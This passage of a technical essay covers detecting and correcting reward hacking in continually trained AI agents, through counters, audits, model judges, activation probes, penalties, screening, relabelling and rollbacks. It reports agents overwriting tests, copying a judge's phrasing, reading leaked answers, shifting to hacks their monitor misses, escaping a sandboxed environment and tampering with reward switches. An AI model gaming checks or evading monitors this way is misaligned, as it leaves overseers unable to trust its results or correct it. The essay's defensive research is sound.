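Operators can also track measures of behaviour, such as edits per request, questions per conversation, failed tool calls, average response length and the use of particular words. Cursor noticed Composer's evasive questions because the editing rate was falling. These measures reveal changes quickly because there is so much data. If an assistant edits in response to 60% of 10,000 requests and later to 58% of another 10,000, the fall is almost three standard errors.

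Counting how often an agent does something, such as asking questions, can reveal a hack that the reward misses, because the count and the reward can move independently. But the count alone doesn't show whether a change is bad. Composer might ask more questions because Cursor has launched in a new market where people write vaguer requests. Operators can avoid most false alarms of this kind by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing those versions over the same hours.

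Tracking more counters also produces more false alarms. With 200 counters, each running the CUSUM above, there would be a false alarm about once every five readings, or roughly once a day. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, but a rise of one standard deviation then takes about 16 readings to catch instead of 10. The slower detection is worth it for most counters, but not for one that tracks something dangerous.

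Counters miss problems that nobody has thought to count, as happened at first with Meta's farewells and OpenAI's goblins. Model judges can help identify new problems to count, because they can group transcripts by what went wrong without a predefined list of faults.

### Comparing the reward with audited outcomes

An audit checks a random sample of cases to establish whether the agent did what the designers wanted. It is the most direct way to supply the second source that the theorem requires. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an agent optimising its own instructions raised its pass rate with a model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did so by adopting the judge's phrasing, and its precision in finding defects didn't change.

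Suppose that the coding assistant's average observed reward, here simply the share of edits that users keep, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after an update. Auditors meanwhile find that the share of sound edits has fallen from 0.55 to 0.50. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

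cases from each version. For the audited rates this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Change the operator wants to detect | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| Observed reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 | about 350 |
| Audited success falls from 0.55 to 0.50 | about 1,560 |
| The same fall, if auditors are wrong 10% of the time | about 2,440 |
| Gap between reward and audit widens from 0.05 to 0.20 | about 250 |

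A service with thousands of requests a second collects the 350 reactions almost at once, but 3,120 audits at 20 minutes each would take one person about six months of full-time work. If the operator does only 100 audits per version, there is a 24% chance that the worse version will do better in them.

In the last row of the table, success falls by only five points, but the gap between the reward and the audit grows by 15, so the change in the gap is much easier to see. The figure of 250 assumes that the user's reaction and the audit disagree about 35% of edits before the update and 40% after it. A wider gap shows that the reward has become a worse measure. It doesn't show that the agent has become worse, since the gap would also widen if users kept more edits while the share of sound ones stayed the same.

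Auditing both versions on the same tasks also saves work. If only the old version succeeds on 10% of tasks and only the new one succeeds on 5%, auditing both on about 470 tasks (940 audits) is enough to detect the drop in success rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a way to collect such paired results. Different models continue the same production conversations, and another model simulates the responses of any tools they use. However, a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulation and behave differently.

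False alarms in audits come from sampling error, which the operator can set in advance, and from changes in the mix of tasks. The main drawback is delay. An automatic outcome such as "no bug reported within 30 days" needs no reviewers, but an agent that updates every five hours will have updated 144 times before the first result arrives. Audits are also poor at finding rare disasters. An operator would have to audit about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a failure that affects one case in 10,000.

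Planted tests can catch some cheating much faster. The agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had access to files left over from earlier evaluations, and some of them read the answers there. Their cheating was exposed when they passed a case that no honest agent could pass. An operator could include such cases deliberately. If a case really has no honest solution, passing it is nearly certain evidence of cheating, but an agent that fails it may still cheat on other kinds of task.

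### Model judges that read transcripts

A language model can read far more transcripts than human auditors can. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges, without special training, on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. For each example, the judge read a task and a response, which sometimes included long sequences of tool use, and estimated the probability of reward hacking.

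The judges' AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean response, ranged from 0.817 to 0.962, where random guessing would give 0.5. At a common threshold, they wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean responses. The best judges detect hacks well on average, but the four strongest of those that covered every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two tool-use datasets than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught there was about 25 to 28 points lower. The tool-use datasets are the closest to what a deployed coding agent does, but they differ from the others in several ways, so tool use may not be the only cause of the drop.

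The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare hacks are. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark from the safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks and flags 2.2% of clean transcripts, the lowest false alarm rate in Quan and colleagues' tests. In 10,000 transcripts with a hack rate of 0.8%, it would find 72 of the 80 hacks and raise about 218 false alarms, so three in four alarms would be false. With a hack rate of 4.1%, about one in three would be false. At the worst judge's false alarm rate, the operator would have to look through some 3,500 clean transcripts. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, and if hacks are rarer in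 ordinary use, a larger share of alarms will be false.

Operators can use a judge to detect trends even if it is too unreliable to establish hacking in a single transcript. If the rate of hacking doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, the good judge's flags would rise from about 290 to 360 per 10,000 transcripts, a difference of nearly three standard errors. OpenAI tracks flags in this way across the steps of a reinforcement learning run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that changes in users and tasks make comparisons harder.

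A trend is meaningful only if the judge's error rate stays the same. The error rate is least likely to stay the same when the judge's verdicts feed back into training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy beforehand poorly predicts its success when it is used this way.

Judges are also better at noticing a hack than at telling when it began, which an operator needs to know to choose a checkpoint for a rollback. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave detectors the outputs and visible scores from six training runs and asked when the hacking began. General-purpose coding agents often spotted the hacking, but some reacted too early to superficial signs and others reacted only after the shortcut had taken over.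 A system built for the task came closer to the actual starting point.

Live conversations contain evidence that test transcripts don't. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and determine whether the model had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. In one, the request was ambiguous and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows. The problem became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained. Judges comparing GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also rediscovered known differences between them without a list of faults to look for.

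Sheahan found that stronger models were better judges, with more accurate flags and better estimates of severity. But a search that starts from unhappy users tends to miss failures that please users. It would have missed Kongsilp's grateful customers and many of the people who enjoyed the flattering GPT-4o. The judges can read a conversation soon after it ends, so delay is a minor problem. The main problems they miss are those that never appear in the text, such as a bug that nobody has triggered yet or a change to the timer that determines what counts as a rejection.

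### Probes on internal activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it works. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so a probe needs little extra compute, and it can raise an alarm before the agent acts.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built a probe for reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They split 103 transcripts of coding tasks, 42 of which contained a successful hack, into pieces about a sentence long. From the training portion, they calculated the difference in average activations between sentences about hacking and the rest of the same transcript. They did the same for sentences in which the model declined to hack, and subtracted one direction from the other. The probe measures how far the model's activations at each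 word fragment point along the resulting direction.

The readings jumped around before a hack, so Meek and colleagues suggest that the highest reading in a stretch of text may be a better warning than the average. If so, methods that accumulate small shifts, such as CUSUM, would suit this signal poorly. Their experiments also give some reason to think that the direction is really connected with hacking. On tests that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated 27% of the time, and limiting its activations along directions like this one cut that to 3% or less.

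The evidence comes from one model and a small number of transcripts. Another model supplied the labels, which agreed only moderately well with human labels. When Meek and colleagues moved from code to ordinary language tasks, the distribution of activations changed, and they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds. An agent that keeps learning may create the same problem, since every update can shift its activations. A threshold that gave few false alarms at first could later give many, or give none because it no longer detects anything.

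Operators can test for this by checking the model for signs of reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fitted its monitor to one clean model and one trained entirely on hacking examples, then applied it to unseen models whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Testing on these mixtures is closer to catching an agent partway through a decline than testing only on the two extremes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows every checkpoint the same tasks and candidate solutions, and probes how the model assesses them. Because the inputs are fixed, a change in the reading can't come from a change in what the model wrote. Among other things, the paper tracks whether the model has learned to predict the proxy reward, which might warn operators before any hack appears.

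A probe for reward hacking probably can't detect a fault that the model doesn't represent as cheating. An assistant that has drifted towards writing plausible code with bugs it hasn't noticed may look the same to the probe as one doing honest work. So may a chatbot that has started saying goodbye more often.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system that begins with probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company accepts false alarms from the probes to catch more problems. A model then reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the suspicious cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that, for sensitive work, the fourth layer is an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person. The company's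 most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. In September 2026, according to Diario TI, the monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that was reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Unlike a forbidden connection, a reward that slowly loses its meaning usually leaves no clear trace.

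According to Diario TI, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it doesn't yet know whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A fault that the probes miss in one transcript has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, but if they miss it in 50, the chance that at least one of those transcripts reaches the reviewer is 92%. Human audits also need a random sample, because auditors who look only at flagged cases can't find faults that all the monitors miss, and the success rate they calculate won't match the product's.

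## When a reward looks wrong, should it be discarded, penalised or corrected?

An alarm warns the operator that some rewards may be wrong, but the agent keeps learning from them unless somebody intervenes. The operator has six main options, most of which give the agent something new to exploit.

| Response | What it teaches the agent about the suspect action | New incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the transition | Nothing directly | Get failures discarded |
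| Penalise it | To avoid whatever set off the monitor | Escape detection |
| Relabel it | The value that the reviewer assigned | Impress the reviewer |
| Repair the reward code | A new value in every future case | Find the next gap |
| Pause learning | Nothing for now | None until training resumes |
| Roll back | Nothing, but recent lessons disappear | The old one, unless the reward changes |

### What discarding hides

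Discarding a transition with a suspect reward prevents the agent from learning directly from it, but can introduce selection bias. If the operator discards failures more often than successes, the average reward rises even though the agent behaves no better.

Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks in each period, earning a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training program discards attempts that time out, all of which are failures.

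| Period | Successes | Failures | Failures discarded | Average reward on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60/90 = 0.67 |
| Second | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60/70 = 0.86 |
| Third | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50/60 = 0.83 |

Between the first and second periods, the agent only becomes more likely to run out of time when it fails. By the third it succeeds less often, yet its average reward is still well above where it started. More generally, if the true success rate is p, and the program discards a share d_s of successes and d_f of failures, the average becomes

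p(1 − d_s) / [p(1 − d_s) + (1 − p)(1 − d_f)],

which is higher than p whenever d_f is greater than d_s.

A broken log can cause this bias by itself, but training can also increase it, as Jackson and colleagues found with Composer's broken tool calls. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides a measured example. The Skywork team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, and at first about 40% of answers reached it. Unfinished answers earned a reward of 0, even if the model was on its way to the right solution, so the team tried excluding them from training.

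Overall accuracy is the share of answers that the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. Because training left out unfinished answers, it rewarded only accuracy on finished ones. That accuracy rose as intended, but the model finished fewer answers and overall accuracy fell. The team calls this a form of reward hacking. The model did no better when the team later tested it with a 32,000-token limit, so the longer answers had no hidden benefit.

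The team also tried a milder version, which left unfinished answers out of the update but still counted their zeros in the average used to judge the finished ones. Its results fell between the two extremes. In the end, Skywork kept the unfinished answers and their low rewards.

An operator who discards data can check for this bias by tracking the share discarded and recalculating the average with every discard counted as a failure. In the table, this gives 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, which reveals the decline.

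### Penalties and screening compared

Wong and colleagues compared penalties with discarding, which they call screening, in two rounds of experiments. Both used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, and programming problems with a loophole. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, and the model could replace the test by writing its own function with that name.

In the first round, in December 2025, the untrained model tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases. After 200 training steps without a monitor, it passed by overwriting the test in 79% of evaluation cases, without a correct solution. In another 14%, it overwrote the test even though it had solved the problem.

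The researchers then attached monitors to the training run. Under the penalty, a flagged answer lost the reward for passing, and under screening, it was left out of the update. With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about zero under the penalty and to 0.9% under screening. With imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening did less damage to the model's programming ability, with scores about 2.3 percentage points higher than under the penalty at the same monitor accuracy. Each setting had only three runs, so one unusual run could make a large difference.

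The second round, published in November 2026, used ten runs per setting, trained for 400 steps, and added two tasks. This time perfect screening failed in four of ten runs. The researchers defined a hack as overwriting the test without solving the problem, and screening removed every such answer. But answers that overwrote the test and did solve the problem stayed in training with full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests. A penalty would at least have counted against overwriting when the answer didn't solve the problem.

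Opryshko and colleagues also compared rejection with penalties, in small simulated grids, as part of the work on agents that screen their own experience.

### Why random errors can be better than predictable ones

The second round also tested more realistic monitors, including an activation probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks and a larger language model acting as a judge. Penalties based on these monitors failed to prevent hacking in most runs. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the realistic ones, even though the judge had classified about 86% of responses correctly before training.

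The rewards explain why a 90% accurate monitor can work. Passing the tests earns 3.0, code that compiles earns another 0.5, and a flag costs 3.0. A hack therefore earns 0.5 if the monitor catches it and 3.5 if it doesn't, and its expected reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

Wong and colleagues put the expected reward of an honest attempt at about 1.25. That figure follows if the model solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts:

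0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Honest work earns more reward than hacking on average, but not on every problem. If the model solves a problem with probability s, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 + 3s, which is more than the 0.8 from hacking only if s is above 20%. On harder problems, hacking still earns more, even with a 90% accurate monitor. This may help explain why easier training problems reduced hacking. Even without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% on the standard problems to 60% on the easiest set.

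With a 70% accurate monitor, the same calculation gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so a hack would still earn more than honesty despite the penalty. Such a monitor still did about as well as the realistic monitors, probably because those did so badly.

To see how a more accurate monitor can do worse, suppose a realistic monitor always detects one kind of hack and never detects another. A detected hack earns 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5. At first 95% of hacks are of the kind it detects, so the average hack earns 0.65, less than under the random monitor. But training shifts the model towards the kind that earns more. When half of the hacks are of the missed kind, the average hack earns 2.0, and when all of them are, it earns 3.5 and the monitor catches nothing. With random errors, every kind of hack has the same 10% chance of escaping, so the model gains nothing by switching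 from one kind to another.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) records such a shift. A simple classifier based on word frequencies set the penalty while a model learned to program. At first the classifier had a 96% chance of ranking a hack as more suspicious than an honest answer. After 240 steps this had fallen to 14%, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round, and 46% of the answers that passed in training were hacks. A separate detector, which reads the model's activations and was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of these hacks.

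That is a good reason to keep at least one monitor out of the reward, but it has to make different mistakes from the monitors in the reward. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language model judge, its accuracy dropped by 43% in the runs they checked, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. All four judges used the same prompt, which may be part of the reason.

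Monitors with predictable errors don't always do worse, though. In the December round, a probe with about 80% accuracy during training kept hacking at zero when paired with a penalty, while hacking averaged 15% with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. The probe had learned from examples of the same family of loopholes, so the model probably had little to gain from the probe's mistakes. An operator who has already seen a hack can build a probe like this, but it offers less protection against new hacks. The judges also scored similarly before training, but models trained against the strongest judge went on to solve 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against the standard judge.

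### How large should a penalty be?

A penalty has to be large enough that a caught hack earns less than an honest failure. In the example above, both earn 0.5, so even a perfect monitor gives the model no direct reason to prefer failing honestly. With a penalty of 4.0 and the same 90% accurate monitor, the expected reward of a hack falls to −0.1, but false alarms also take more reward away from honest attempts.

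*HACKTRACE* tested the activation-based detector with different penalty weights. After 120 steps, the model cheated 81% of the time with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1, it cheated between 30% and 39% of the time under the two penalties tested. Over a longer run, the detector reduced cheating to 0.0%, while a penalty based on the model's own reports of cheating left it at 50.9%.

Very large penalties cause a different failure. When Wong and colleagues set the maximum penalty at twice the reward for a correct solution and scaled it with the probe's suspicion score, the model stopped solving problems altogether in 40% of runs. Almost every answer carried some penalty, so on a hard problem, making no serious attempt could earn a higher reward than trying and failing. Composer exploited a similar loophole, but in this case the penalty created it.

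False alarms can also lead to a monitor becoming less effective. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never began hacking, but the probe at first flagged about 60% of its answers. Training gradually changed the model's activations until the flags had almost disappeared. In tests on known hacks, the share the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. Someone watching only the run would not have noticed this decline, because the agent behaved well and false alarms became rarer.

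Screening avoids this damage because a flagged answer contributes no reward for the model to respond to. The probes used for screening showed no such change in the model's activations, though hacks that a probe missed from the start could still spread. With the judges, screening was no better than penalties.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar problem with penalties on a model's written reasoning. The penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI recommends against strong pressure of this kind because it can remove an operator's best source of warnings while only partly reducing the cheating.

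The choice therefore depends on what kind of monitor the operator has. Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes and using larger, more capable models as judges, and accepting more false alarms from both to catch more hacks. They tested this on a medical chatbot that had learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses. Their improved probe caught about 75% of the hacks in a test set but also flagged 48% of the clean answers. Combined with screening and easier training questions, the probe cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

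An error rate like that would be hard to justify for a penalty, because nearly half of the good answers would be punished. Screening only discards them, and a product with millions of users usually has enough data without them. In a task about writing biographies, the same combination reduced hacking by 9 points, while a penalty from a stronger judge reduced it by 86.2 points. No method in these experiments eliminated hacking without reducing performance, and all of the experiments used a small model with one known loophole per task.

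### Putting the right number in

Relabelling replaces the suspect reward with a better one, so the agent learns what the action was worth. It works if the reviewer knows the right answer, but people can review only a small share of live data. If staff found 1% of the hacks in the programming example and relabelled each with a reward of 0.5, the average reward for a hack would still be 3.47. Hand labels are more useful when staff also use them to retrain the reward model or a judge, which can then score the unreviewed data more accurately.

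Automatic correction can cover more data, but in practice it often just discards suspect rewards. *TRUER* (2026) tested automatic correction on 92,160 answers to mathematics problems. The original reward went to answers that matched the model's most common answer to the question, and the correction system looked for questions where that most common answer was wrong. It cut false rewards from 4,012 to 1,081 but raised the number of correct answers that went unrewarded from 1,088 to 2,284. Overall reward accuracy rose from 94.47% to 96.35%.

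When the system intervened on a wrong majority answer, it found the right one 48 times and withheld a label 357 times. It also withheld 99 correct majority answers. Question visits with a usable learning signal fell from 2,557 to 2,105. This may be worthwhile, because withholding a label only slows learning, while rewarding a wrong answer teaches an error. But if the questions left without labels are mostly hard, the agent will practise less on the tasks where it needs help.

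Another approach leaves individual labels alone and corrects for the channel's average error. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work proving that an operator who knows the error rates can construct a reward that is right on average. Suppose users keep 20% of bad edits and reject 10% of good ones. If r is 1 for a kept edit and 0 for a rejected one, the corrected reward is

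(r − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1).

A kept edit now counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. Good edits average exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0.

If those error rates were the same for every kind of edit, the correction would hardly be needed, because better edits would already earn more on average. The correction matters when the rates differ, for example if users miss more bugs in long edits than in short ones. The operator then needs a separate estimate for each kind of edit. The estimates also go out of date as the agent learns. If it starts writing bad edits that users keep 60% of the time, the old formula gives those edits an average corrected reward of 0.57 instead of 0. Fresh audits could reveal the change, but by then the agent has been learning from the wrong correction.

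Repairing the reward code has the widest effect because it changes every later reward. In a training run that OpenAI describes, a model found two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. The hacking rate fell sharply after staff patched the bugs behind them. A patch that closes the loophole also doesn't rely on a monitor, which the model could learn to evade.

However, a repair can leave the same fault in another layer of the system. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding system in which the surrounding software corrected some of the agent's invalid steps. If the attempt then succeeded, the agent was rewarded for those steps too. The developers changed the rule so that invalid formats, duplicate tool calls and exhausted budgets end the attempt with zero reward. But the new check runs on each command after another program has cleaned it up, so badly formed output can still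 earn a reward if that program repairs it.

If the agent learns from a replay buffer, the operator also has to recalculate or remove the stored rewards, or the old formula will keep influencing updates after the patch. The value function needs retraining too, because it learned to predict total reward under the old formula.

### When pausing or rolling back is cheap

Pausing learning gives staff time to investigate without making the agent worse. Users can keep using the incumbent, so a pause does little harm if that version is sound and its environment changes slowly. An agent that normally updates every five hours misses 67 updates in a two-week pause. If the incumbent already has the fault, though, users keep encountering it throughout the pause.

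OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause of that length in the reinforcement learning of models the company intended to release. OpenAI paused because of a security incident and a new model's growing hacking ability, not because of a faulty reward. It says the wider security work came at great cost and caused delays, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. When there is an urgent security alert, OpenAI now expects staff by default to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

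A default like that suits rare alarms. If every false alarm from the 200 behaviour counters described earlier paused learning for a cycle, the agent would lose roughly a fifth of its updates. It would make more sense for most counters to trigger an audit and for only a few serious alarms to stop training.

Rolling back helps when the current version is already bad, and it loses the least training when the fault is recent. If the last good checkpoint is five hours old, the agent loses one update. But the restored agent will probably learn the hack again if the reward is unchanged. In the programming experiments, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, even though each saw the data in a different order. The operator should also avoid training the restored version on the bad version's data. Jackson and colleagues try to train Composer only on data from the version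 being updated, partly because using another version's data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Rolling back an older fault discards more useful learning. Suppose each update raises an agent's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, but one update also introduces a fault that lowers it by 3 points. Rolling back is worthwhile only if the fault is less than 30 updates old, or a little over six days at Cursor's pace. If the operator learns of the fault from bug reports 30 days later, a rollback would lose more than 14 points to recover 3. It would then be better to repair the reward and continue training, unless the fault is dangerous enough that nobody should use the agent in the meantime.

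Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo all the effects of its actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around restrictions on its test environment and posted its work to a public contest on training small language models quickly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The company paused internal access to the model, built new tests from failures like this one, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. These steps made a repeat less likely but could not undo the disclosure.

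As with GPT-4o, there may also be no clean version to return to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An operator should at least keep checkpoints for longer than its slowest quality measure takes to produce results.

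A fault can also pass into models that a rollback doesn't touch, as happened with ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the "Nerdy" personality, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. To contain such a fault, an operator needs a record of which later models and datasets drew on the affected version.

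## Would an agent that judges changes by its present goals protect its reward?

The defences described so far rely on a person or a monitor outside the agent to notice a bad reward and step in. Under current-utility optimisation, the agent judges changes by its present goals, which would give it its own reason to leave the reward alone. A change that made reward easier to earn but achieved less of those goals would count as a loss. The theory supports this for agents that can foresee the effects of changing themselves, but they would have the same reason to protect goals that are wrong.

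### A machine that needs a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the strictest version of the idea, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, which gives each situation a number. Typically u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search tries out rewrites until it can prove that

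u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The second option includes every better rewrite the search might find later, so the machine doesn't accept the first small improvement if waiting is worth more. The proof also has to cover everything the new code would do, including its own later rewrites.

The machine can even rewrite u, but only if it proves that the new u is better according to the old one. A function that gave every situation the maximum score would fail this test unless adopting it led to more of what the old function measures.

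As a modification gate, the proof rule never makes a false acceptance by the standard of u if the axioms are true, but it does make false rejections. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can never accept some good rewrites, and with limited time it will miss many more. Nobody can write axioms that predict how programmers will react to next week's checkpoint, so a coding assistant with this gate would probably never change. Practical gates use statistical evidence instead of proof.

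### Why a perfect planner leaves its goals alone

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a short proof that an agent of this general kind won't choose to alter its own utility function. At each step, Hibbard's agent picks an action a and also a policy π′ that will take over at the next step. The value of policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha),

averaged over what the agent might observe next, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent picks the action and successor with the highest value.

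The agent has no reason to switch to another policy. Switching could be strictly better only if the other policy did better than the present one after at least one possible observation. This is impossible because both policies are judged by u, and the present policy already chooses the best available action and successor in every situation.

The proof assumes that γ is constant, that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. The last assumption is false for any product whose operator retrains it. Hibbard's agent also plans perfectly, using no time or computation, so it never chooses to change anything. Schmidhuber's machine has limited time and can gain a lot by replacing slow code. In both designs, though, the agent judges a new utility function by its current one, so it has little to gain by switching.

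### Three ways to score the future

An agent's response to such an offer depends on how it predicts and scores what comes next. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. Typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

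A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions after the change. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose that the agent's present play earns an average utility of 0.6 per step, that careless play earns 0.1, and that γ is 0.9. A steady utility of x per step is then worth x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x. Counting from the first move after the decision, the three agents calculate:

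| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can reach the highest possible value in any environment by making its utility function constant. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but it can wreck itself by accident because it sees no difference between changing and staying the same. The realistic agent accepts a change only if its actions would still be the best ones by its original utility function, as with faster code that behaves the same way. This holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, which improves on Hibbard's result. Everitt and colleagues also warn that ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises whatever reward arrives at each step, creates the hedonistic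 agent's incentive.

### The switch that makes rocks valuable

Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to reward functions and call it current-reward-function optimisation. A standard agent tries to maximise the sum of R_t(s_t), where s_t is the situation at step t and R_t is the reward function in force at that step. A current-reward agent deciding at step k maximises the sum of R_k(s_t) instead, so it scores the whole future by the function it has when it decides.

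Opryshko and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world. Each diamond in a goal area earns +1 per step and each rock earns −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. The designers still want diamonds. Suppose that 20 steps remain and the agent has time to bring in only one object. Bringing in a diamond directly takes 5 steps and leaves 15 steps of reward. Pressing the switch first takes 3 more steps and leaves 12.

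| Plan | Scored by the reward in force at each step | Scored by the present reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch and bring a diamond | 15 | 15 |
| Press the switch and bring a rock | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × (−1) = −12 |
| Press the switch and bring a diamond | 12 | 12 |

The standard agent presses the switch and brings a rock because 120 is the highest number in its column. The current-reward agent leaves the switch alone and earns 15, so a dashboard of observed reward would make the standard agent look eight times as good.

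Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report an experiment in a similar world, where the agent could push around the words that defined its reward. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper with them and collected more observed reward. The current-reward agent didn't tamper and did much better at gathering diamonds. It had learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and followed whichever one the current reward description named. This method works when the designers can list in advance everything the reward might depend on.

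A deployed assistant is harder to build this way, because the agent must use its present reward function to evaluate futures that haven't happened. Users can't say whether they would keep an edit that nobody has written, so the assistant needs a reward model to stand in for them, and the protection is only as good as that model. Current assistants also don't usually decide whether to be retrained. A training program changes their weights, so something has to make the comparison for them, as Opryshko and colleagues' gate does with learned estimates.

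### Planning for changes or ignoring them

Current-reward agents come in two kinds, which correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of the earlier paper. The first kind plans with the knowledge that its reward function may change and that its later self will follow the new one. The second ignores this and chooses each action as if its present reward function would control all its later actions.

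In the table, both kinds of agent leave the switch alone, but the one that ignores changes does so only because the detour adds 3 steps. Suppose the switch lies directly on the way to the diamond, so that pressing it adds no steps. The agent that ignores changes expects to bring a diamond either way, scores both routes at 15 and may well step on the switch. Its reward function then favours rocks, so it brings a rock, which is worth −15 by the original reward. An agent that plans for changes foresees this and walks around the switch, however long that takes.

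Everitt and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that an agent that plans for changes to its reward function has no reason to influence the function except to preserve it, and that an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence it at all. Planning therefore gives better protection against accidental changes. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

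An operator may end up with one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, naturally plan for changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, may naturally ignore them.

### Protecting the function but not its inputs

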